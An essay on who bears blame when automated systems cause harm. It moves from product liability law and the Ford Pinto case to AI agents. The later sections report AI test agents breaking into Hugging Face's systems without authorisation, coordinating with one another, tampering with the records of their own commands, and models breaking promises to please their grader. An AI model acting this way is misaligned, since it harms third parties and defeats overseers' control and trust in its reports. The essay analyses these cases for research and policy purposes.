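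Some states make the victim's task easier. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal's decision in the Pinto case, quotes a two-part test from the state supreme court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design caused the injury and the maker cannot prove that its benefits outweigh its dangers. Under the second part, the pedestrian does not have to design a better program, because the carmaker has to justify the swerve.

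### The European Union's new directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass matching national laws, so no court has yet decided a case under it. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a software update or an AI system's continued learning changes them substantially, in which case the directive treats them as newly on the market from that moment.

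The directive does not separate manufacturing defects from design defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the manufacturer is liable whether or not it was careless. Software, including AI systems and cloud programs, counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

The directive still makes a malfunction easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if the victim shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A similar case would be brakes that fail at a red light. The victim does not have to explain the failure, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

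The pedestrian hit by the swerving car would normally have to prove the defect. If his claim is plausible, though, he can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If he still faces excessive difficulty, particularly because the case is technically complex, he only has to show that the product was probably defective. The directive mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that someone suing over an AI system need not explain what makes it hard to understand.

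This easier standard of proof helps when facts are missing, but the hard question about the swerve may not be factual. Even if the car's records showed that it detected the pedestrian, compared two paths and chose the pavement, the court would still have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a car to protect a pedestrian before its own passenger.

The directive is stricter about learning machines than Matthias was. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software they still control.

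One defence might reopen the responsibility gap. A maker is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under the maker's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so the maker's own ignorance is no excuse. Member states can abolish the defence for particular kinds of product. A carmaker could argue that nobody could have discovered what its system was going to learn. The victim could reply that everyone knew the system might learn something dangerous, and that this was the defect. California's Assembly Bill 316 leaves room for a similar argument.

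If the maker is liable, the user's carelessness cannot reduce what the maker owes the victim, although the victim's own carelessness can. A court therefore could not cut the maker's payment by shifting the AI's fault to the user, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. But the directive covers only people who suffer death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they do not use for work. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm cannot claim under it, and neither can a business whose records an AI deletes.

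In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped some of these victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims whom the product directive does not cover must therefore rely mainly on existing national law.

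### What Ford knew about the Pinto

In both Europe and the United States, a malfunction is usually easier to prove than a harmful design choice. But American juries can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss and are meant to punish the defendant. A company is most exposed to them when it acted knowingly.

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Ford Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her. A float in the carburetor had soaked up so much gasoline that it sank, flooding the engine and stalling the car in the middle lane. Another car braked but hit the Pinto from behind at 28 to 37 mph. The fuel tank ruptured and the car filled with flames. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with burns over his whole body.

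The crash began with a malfunction when a float sank, but Ford was punished for where it had chosen to put the fuel tank. Because of the car's styling, the tank sat behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision, next to exposed bolts that could puncture it. In Ford's tests, the tank leaked after impacts at 21 mph. According to the evidence at trial, changes costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe when a car of that size hit it at 34 to 38 mph. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money.

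The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions, and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that figure. Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) corrects a newspaper story, published 29 years after the appeal ruling, which said the appeal court had ordered Ford to pay $125 million.

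The popular account of Ford's reasons is also misleading. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make the car safer because a cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that earlier changes would not be profitable. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reproduced the figures from a Ford memorandum.

| | Number | Amount for each | Total |
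|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from burns prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

These figures are real, but they concern fuel leaks in rollovers, while the Pinto's problem was with rear-end collisions. They also cover 12.5 million cars and light trucks, not just Pintos. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared the memorandum for the federal road-safety regulator, which had itself supplied the $200,000 figure for each death.

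The Court of Appeal relied instead on an April 1971 report. In it, Ford's engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to add padding around the fuel tank or a lining inside it, which would save $10.9 million in 1974 and 1975. The passage the court quotes does not assign a dollar value to a life. Ford built Gray's car in October 1971, so a delay that began in 1974 cannot explain its tank. The report is better evidence of the managers' attitude than of why Gray died, and Copp's testimony did more to connect their decision with her car.

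Even so, the court concluded that Ford had weighed "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", so the popular account is fairly close to what the court believed, though it has the wrong memorandum. The court's version is not neutral either, because an appeal court has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that won. According to a teaching note from the business school AGSM, another jury, in Indiana, acquitted Ford of criminal charges over a 1978 Pinto crash that killed three young women.

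The California jury could award punitive damages only if it found malice, which can consist of consciously disregarding the probability that one's conduct will injure people, even without wanting to hurt anyone. Ford objected to the judge's use of the phrase "possible results", arguing that it would turn almost any design decision into malice because a safer design is nearly always possible. The court agreed that "probability" was more accurate, but found that the jury could not have misunderstood because the judge had also explained that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car.

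### Whether it is safer not to do the sums

Economists object more broadly that punishing companies for weighing costs against lives discourages them from thinking carefully about safety. Nobody can make a car perfectly safe, and money spent on one danger cannot be spent on another. A company that compares the cost of each improvement with the harm it would prevent should save more people for the same money than one that guesses.

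The rollover memorandum shows how much depends on the price of a life. If we keep Ford's other figures, the $11 change would have been worth making at any value per death above

(137.5 − 12.1 − 1.5) / 180 = $0.69 million

The US Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at about $13 million, well above this threshold even after allowing for inflation. Ford's own method would have supported making the change if it had used a similar value. The analysis produced the result that shocked people because it valued each death at $200,000.

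In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi had nearly 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had left out a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of the improvement with the lives it would save. In others, it had done no analysis. Doing the analysis did not protect the company and tended to make the punishment heavier. Companies that had used a higher value for each life also tended to face larger awards, although one might expect jurors to be more lenient toward them. Jurors may have used the company's figure as a starting point, so a higher figure led to a larger award.

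If real juries behave this way, a company that sells a dangerous car is legally safer if it never does the calculation, because there is then no memorandum for a lawyer to find. This matters especially for autonomous vehicles, because their makers often have to write such judgements down as numbers, as Uber did when it defined an emergency. Companies may also struggle to convince judges that cost-effective precautions should excuse them, and Rachlinski and Wistrich cite another of Viscusi's papers as evidence of this.

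In the Pinto case, the court upheld punitive damages against Ford because there was evidence that managers knew people would probably burn and that a repair was cheap, not merely because Ford had counted the cost. The court also noted that the federal penalty for breaking car safety standards was at most $800,000 for a related series of offences. That would not do much to deter a company that could save $10.9 million by waiting, but punitive damages can make waiting the more expensive choice. Under the *Barker* test, a maker also has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the dangers, which is hard to do if it has never compared them.

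This is a good defence of the verdict against Ford, but it does not fully answer Viscusi. A company might value lives generously, honestly conclude that an improvement is not worth its cost, and still face a heavier punishment than a rival that never made the comparison. Judges could tell jurors that weighing costs against lives is not malicious in itself, though it is hard to know how many jurors this would persuade.

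### How judges treat a driverless taxi

Judges decide some injury cases without a jury, and they too may react differently to human and machine drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich's research covers 967 judges, most of them trial judges in the United States. In every version of both stories they used, a taxi hits a pedestrian because light reflecting off a mirrored building makes the road look clear, either to a human driver or to a self-driving car's sensors. The same company runs both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that the two had similar accident rates.

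In the first study, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. The judges divided the fault between her and the company.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault for the company | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who gave the company at least half | 67% | 51% |

The second row matters more to the pedestrian, because she would receive nothing if the company bore less than half the fault. Replacing the human driver with a machine therefore changed the outcome for about one judge in six.

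Some of the judges read a version that named the human driver. The company's average share was 39% when the driver was Brad, 43% when he was DeShawn and 47% when she was Bonnie. The share in Bonnie's case did not differ significantly from the share in the self-driving taxi's case, so part of the judges' harshness may have little to do with how they think about machines.

In the second study, the company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set compensation for a man's pain and suffering. The 339 judges who named a figure awarded an average of $330,000 if the taxi drove itself and $256,000 if a person drove it. A few very large awards inflated both averages, and the median was $100,000 in both cases. The difference was clearest at the low end, with 13% of judges awarding nothing if a person drove but only 6% if the taxi drove itself. A statistical test that allowed for the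 uneven spread of awards still found a reliable difference.

These results are hard to explain as a reaction to the taxi making a choice, because nothing in the stories suggests that it selected a victim, and sensors that mistake a pedestrian for clear road are closer to a malfunction. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges may have been thinking of the engineers, since a person can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, while a machine's mistake may result from poor decisions or inadequate testing. That would fit the view that people hold the makers responsible, but the defendant was a taxi company and the stories did not mention who had built the car. The judges may also have distrusted a new technology. Among those who stated their politics, the kind of driver made much more difference to Republicans, whose average award roughly doubled from $172,000 to $365,000, than to Democrats.

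Rachlinski and Wistrich also cite contrary evidence from a 2004 paper by Naquin and Kurtzberg, which reported that people held organisations less accountable for accidents caused by technology than for those caused by human behaviour.

### Choice, proof and knowledge

The law might treat a machine's decision differently from a malfunction because the machine made a choice, or only because the two usually differ in what victims can prove and what makers knew. We can find out which by considering the machine's choice separately from what its makers knew.

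Suppose a company knows that one in 50,000 of its steering motors will fail, and it sells a million cars anyway. About 20 motors will fail, and none of those failures will result from a decision by the car. Yet a California jury could find that the company consciously disregarded probable injury, and punish it as the jury in the Pinto case punished Ford. The California Supreme Court applied the same idea to drunk drivers, who may have to pay punitive damages for crashes they did not intend if they chose to drive knowing how dangerous their driving was likely to be.

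Suppose a trained car selects a path that hits a pedestrian, and nobody at the company foresaw this or had reason to expect it. The company may owe compensation, but there would be little reason to punish it. Punishment therefore seems to depend on what the maker knew, not on whether the machine made a decision. Compensation depends mostly on proof, and malfunctions may not remain easier to prove than harmful decisions. A burned brake line may leave little evidence, whereas the data from Uber's car let investigators reconstruct its decisions to a tenth of a second.

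A choice matters most when it is a written crash rule, because the rule is evidence of what the makers knew. In the Pinto case, the Court of Appeal repeated the principle that people legally intend any result they know is substantially certain to follow from their actions. A company that programs a million cars to protect their occupants over pedestrians can hardly claim it didn't expect one of them to kill a pedestrian. The company with the faulty steering motors knew just as much, but its victims would have to find a document that proves it.

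## Whether harm by an AI agent is a choice or a fault, and what deployers should expect

When an AI agent harms someone, the victim may find no written rule that shows what its makers were willing to accept. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses how to reach it. Its developers reward it during training for reaching goals, and it may learn to do so in ways they never considered.

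OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a harmless example. A program being trained to play a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. No part of the program broke, and it did what its training had rewarded, but its developers had wanted it to race.

There is a good case for calling such behaviour a decision, because it can change in response to new information. An agent that learns that a shortcut will earn nothing may drop it and try something else, whereas no information will fix a worn brake or a cracked lens. The agent would also probably do the same thing again in the same situation, but that alone is weak evidence of a decision, since a cracked lens also misreads the road every time.

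The argument for calling harm by an AI agent a fault is that the makers wanted something else, as with the misread sensor. But by that standard every unwanted choice is a malfunction, and a company could call almost anything its agent chose a glitch.

It seems better to say that the agent made a decision and that the fault lay in how people trained it. The closest equivalent in product law is a design defect. People can then be angry about the agent's choice and still hold its makers responsible for building an agent that would choose that way.

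### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened.

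According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were told to use did not let anyone in. They soon worked out how to produce the codes in other ways, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it. METR concluded that they joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never made that check.

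Much of this looks like a choice. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated, then continued after a different agent posted "GO", as if that were permission. Some refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical", so agents that read the same messages could act differently. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and damage does not seem to have been the agents' aim, but they knowingly used the break-in as a means to an end.

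The case for a fault is also strong. OpenAI did not want the agents to behave this way. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training then reinforced the searching. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what happened in July, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The test made matters worse, because the agents rarely gave up and many had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198.

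As in the Uber crash, other failures played a part. The software meant to isolate the agents had security flaws. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests, and it later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not see what this meant. The security flaws were malfunctions and the missing monitoring was a human failure, but neither would have hurt Hugging Face if the agents had not looked for a way out.

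### Rogue, misaligned or foreseeable

People described the attack in words that put the fault in different places. Early coverage, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), reported OpenAI's statement that two of its models were responsible. The word "rogue" suggests that the agents broke free of their makers' control, which makes OpenAI look almost like a second victim. The blogger Willison (2026) files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks", but also quotes a technology executive at another affected company who blamed "the rogue agent". Both descriptions can be right, since the attack was an accident on OpenAI's part but not on the agents'.

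In its August account, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned", a word AI researchers use for behaviour that departs from what a system's developers intend. The word attributes the actions to the agents but implies that the developers should have prevented them. OpenAI also wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is a fair description, but a company can be at fault for something it never ordered. OpenAI partly accepted this when it acknowledged testing the models with reduced safeguards and missing early signs of trouble.

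California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the charge as testing a "dangerous" product without the protections it needed. We call a product or a dog dangerous when someone ought to keep it under control, so the word directs attention to the owner.

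The lawyers also say that the models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a park can foresee a bite without knowing whom the dog will bite. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27, well before the attack. The state adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents before July can be evidence of what the company should have foreseen by then.

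California brought two claims against OpenAI, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and that it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Both claims concern what the company did and what it told the public, so the state does not have to prove whether the agents made a decision or malfunctioned, or what kind of product defect they had. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, did raise such questions. Its claims include two counts of negligence and two under product liability law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

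OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is an awkward defence, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab has identified. Blaming a rogue agent would probably not help much in court, since Assembly Bill 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Headline writers still use the word "rogue", as in CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

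### Why a choice can be worse news than a breakdown

A broken part often affects one machine, but every copy of a trained agent has the same dispositions. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm in a given month. The company should expect an average of one harm a month, whatever the cause. Harms from independent breakdowns would usually be spread over many months, whereas a shared disposition could cause many harms at once if all the copies meet the situation that triggers it together.

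| | Independent breakdowns | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no harm | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more harms | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A company whose agents share a dangerous disposition will therefore see nothing wrong in most months, so a clean record is weak evidence that the agents are safe. Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns, because copies meet different situations.

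The Hugging Face attack fits the second column less well than it first appears to. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But they were reading one another's messages, so this was not 533 separate tests of the same disposition. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The models' behavior also depended heavily on their surroundings. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

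A shared disposition also has an advantage, because developers can correct it in every copy at once, whereas mechanics have to repair faulty brakes one car at a time. But the disposition is hard to find, because an agent disposed to please whoever scores its work will behave the same as one disposed to do what its developers intend, as long as the scoring is right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Others learned the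 reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even when OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. This supports calling its behaviour a decision, because it changed with the model's beliefs about the consequences. It equally supports calling the behaviour a fault, because the developers did not intend to produce a model that would follow the grader over them. The method also avoids relying on a model's written reasoning, which often does not match its final action.

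The experiment shows how training can give a model such a disposition, but not how often this happens. It used coding tasks, and the evidence that grader-pleasing increased was mixed on two of the four main sets. The versions tested were also unfinished. The Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with their scorer looks similar, but nobody has run this test on the model mainly responsible for the attack.

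If copies share dispositions, people are right to think worse of an agent after another copy of it misbehaves. But people seem to extend that judgement well beyond copies. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had participants read about an office assistant that was either a human or an AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software for its work. Participants rated how likely each group was to act immorally, from 1 to 7. In the first study, 720 people rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. In the second, 684 people rated all AIs and all humans.

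| Group | After ordinary conduct by one member | After misconduct by one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When one assistant behaved badly, people thought less of its own kind, whether it was a chatbot or a human, and the two effects did not differ significantly. But only the AI's misconduct changed what people thought of the wider group, AIs in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this is because people see AIs as more alike than humans. People still thought humans in general were more likely to act immorally than AIs in general, so the "double standard" is that opinion of AIs fell more quickly, not that it ended up lower.

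Neither study included a malfunction, so we cannot tell whether one AI's choice damages the reputation of other AIs more than a malfunction does. Earlier research by Longoni and colleagues, which Manoli and colleagues summarise, suggests that a mistake may be enough to cause such damage. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, an AI's mistakes in running welfare programmes affected opinions of similar AIs more than a human's mistakes affected opinions of other humans. A company that deploys a careful agent may therefore lose trust because somebody else's agent chose badly or made a mistake.

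### Advice for deployers

After an incident, a deployer needs records that can show what caused it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also find out whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. A deployer using another company's model cannot answer the question about training on its own, so it should get the developer to agree in advance to help.

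The best-supported advice is to keep these records where the agent cannot change them. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, and in about 7% of them agents had made some commands appear to do something they didn't. The alterations METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so a deployer should save that too, although future agents might hide more of it. This evidence comes from a single incident, but it shows directly that agents can tamper with the record of their own actions.

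Records may also show when the company first knew. California's lawyers say that OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. According to OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring prompted the investigation, and it then notified Hugging Face. A log of who received each alert and who, if anyone, approved the agent's actions should make such disputes easier to settle. Such a log could hurt a company in court, as Ford's records did in the Pinto case, but a company without records will struggle to prove that it had no warning.

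Deployers should also save enough information to rerun the same situation. This is an inference from Højmark and colleagues' method, and nobody seems to have tested it as a way to settle blame. If most fresh copies of the agent repeat the harmful act, the cause is probably a disposition. If they stop when they learn that the act will earn nothing, the agent probably decided to act for the reward. If the act occurs only on one damaged server, a malfunction is more likely.

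A public statement about an incident should describe both the agent's act and the company's part in it. Suppose an agent deletes a neighbouring business's records to free up space, as in one of the cases Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors. The company could write: "Our agent deleted the records. We had given it permission to delete files and had not required a backup." Writing that the agent "went rogue" would leave out the company's part. Calling the deletion a glitch might mislead customers into thinking that repairing one machine had removed the danger.

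The evidence for this advice is indirect. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI more when it chose the means itself, and Joo found weak evidence that describing an AI as humanlike reduces the company's share of the blame. Neither study tested a company's announcement. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them, so blaming the machine may not shift blame away from the company. The better reasons to give a complete description are that it is accurate and that other companies running the same model need to know what to fix.

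Finally, a deployer should not assume that fewer harms will mean less outrage. If we treat outrage as something that adds up across incidents, then

total outrage = number of harms × average outrage per harm

In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, blame of the AI rose from 47 to 74 when the AI chose the hack itself. If outrage rose in the same proportion, the number of harms would have to fall by more than about 36% (1 − 47/74) before total outrage fell. This is only an illustration, since nobody has tracked public outrage as a rate of harm changed, and ratings from different incidents may not simply add up. Harms that occur together, as they can when agents share a disposition, may also attract more attention than the same number spread over several years.

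An agent's lower rate of harm may help its deployer more if people can compare it with the human rate. Bigman and Gray's participants seemed to give a program credit for its better success rate only when they could compare it directly with a doctor. They were choosing who should decide, not reacting to an injury, so we can only infer that the same would hold after an incident. News of an agent's mistake usually reaches people without any comparison, so a deployer that wants credit for causing fewer harms should publish its figures beside those for people doing the same work.

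## Whether systems that hand decisions to people cause less harm or only less blame

A deployer can also try to prevent harm through deferral, which means having its agent hand some decisions to a person or wait for a person's approval before acting. Fewer people get hurt if that person catches the agent's mistakes, but if the person approves everything, the same harms happen and there is now a human to blame.

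### Four ways to defer

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers receives a $5,000 invoice that may be fake. The company could have designed the agent in any of four ways.

| Design | What the agent does with the invoice | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Gives an opinion and pays nothing | Deciding whether to pay, and paying |
| Asking for approval | Prepares the payment and waits | Approving or rejecting it |
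| Handing over when unsure | Pays the invoices it is confident about and passes this one on | Deciding the doubtful cases |
| Refusing to act | Leaves the invoice unpaid | Nothing, unless somebody notices |

Advising and asking for approval both give a person the final say, which most people prefer to letting a machine decide. But a person who gets advice still has to make the payment themselves, whereas approving one takes only a click. An agent that hands over only when unsure still decides which invoices a person sees, so nobody will check a fake invoice if the agent is confident it is genuine.

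### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose 2% of these invoices are fake, and the company cannot recover the money once the agent has paid. If the agent acts alone, each invoice costs the company an average of 2% of $5,000, or $100, in losses. Asking an accountant to check costs $20 of the accountant's time. The total then depends on the catch rate, which is the share of bad payments that the accountant stops:

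cost of asking = c + (1 − r)pL

where c is the cost of the check, r is the catch rate, p is the chance of a loss and L is its size. If the accountant catches 70% of the fakes, the total is 20 + 0.3 × 100 = $50, half the cost of letting the agent act alone. If the accountant catches only 10%, it is 20 + 0.9 × 100 = $110, and the company would do better not to ask. Asking pays only if

r > c / pL = 20 / 100 = 20%

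Mistaken rejections and delays can both raise this threshold. If the accountant wrongly rejects 5% of genuine invoices, and each mistake costs $400 in late fees and annoyed suppliers, that adds about $20 per invoice, and the accountant has to catch about 40% of the fakes to be worth asking. If waiting for an answer costs more than $80, even an accountant who never makes a mistake is not worth asking.

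The company can do much better if the agent can identify the risky invoices. Suppose nine in ten invoices have a 0.2% chance of being fake and the remaining tenth have an 18.2% chance, so the average is still 2%.

| Accountant's catch rate | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only about the risky tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $100 | $50 | $38 |
| 10% | $100 | $110 | $93 |

Even the careless accountant's checks are now worthwhile, because the company pays for a tenth as many of them and the invoices the accountant sees include most of the fakes.

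### How a system learns when to ask

Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) that a program that recognises patterns, such as printed letters, should decline to decide a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. The rule doesn't account for who handles the case next, so it can send a person exactly the cases that the person is bad at.

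Researchers on "learning to defer" added the person to the calculation. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as the field's early work. On this approach, the system should hand over a case if

chance the machine is wrong − chance the person is wrong > cost of asking

with the cost again measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the machine and the person are equally likely to be wrong, there is no point in asking, however unsure the machine is.

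To teach a system this rule, developers need past cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one option to the model's usual answers, which is to hand the case to the person. Training rewards the model for choosing the right answer and for handing over cases that the person got right, so it gradually learns what the person is good at.

Newer systems can choose among several people and keep learning while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test on small, grainy pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The researchers sorted labels from real people into three groups and added errors so that each group was reliable on only four kinds of picture. One group, for example, was reliable on frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The penalty for consulting a group was a twentieth of the penalty for a wrong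 answer. The system learned to send pictures to the groups better suited to them, and the people it consulted were right substantially more often than those consulted by other methods. But no group was reliable on dogs, and a system cannot solve that problem by choosing better among the groups.

The labels in that test came from stored data, so nobody had to work through a long queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with a language model whose human experts can review only so many cases. A question may then be worth asking when the experts have time but not when they are busy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time, as an accountant's might late in the day.

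A harder problem with learning from reviews is that the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over. If our payment agent wrongly rates one kind of fake invoice as safe, it will never send those invoices to the accountant, so the accountant will never correct it. The company could reduce this danger by having the accountant check a few invoices at random, including some that the agent rates as safe.

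### How many errors people catch

Whether human review reduces harm depends on how often reviewers catch harmful requests, and we can't infer that from a high approval rate. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. If 98% of those requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 98% of them. To learn whether the users were paying attention, we would need to know what share of the harmful requests they approved.

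Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, but the figures do not measure how many mistakes either group caught.

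Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring how often people catch a machine's errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
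|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If accountants did as well as the inexperienced radiologists, the company in our example would break even by asking them about every invoice. The comparison is rough, because radiologists who recognize a bad suggestion can still choose the wrong category. Real reviewers may also do worse, because nearly a third of the later suggestions the radiologists saw were wrong, and people who see a mistake only once in 50 cases have less reason to stay alert.

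Adding a person may even make a good machine's decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

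People who are better than the machine at a task seem to know when to overrule it, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong moments. Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the people who review its decisions may now more often be worse than the machine, as the people judging hotel reviews were. They could still be useful if they have information that the machine lacks. For example, an accountant who phones the supplier could help without being better than the agent at reading invoices.

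### The person nearest the machine

A reviewer who catches few of a system's errors may still be blamed for the ones they miss. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is common in automated systems. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation.

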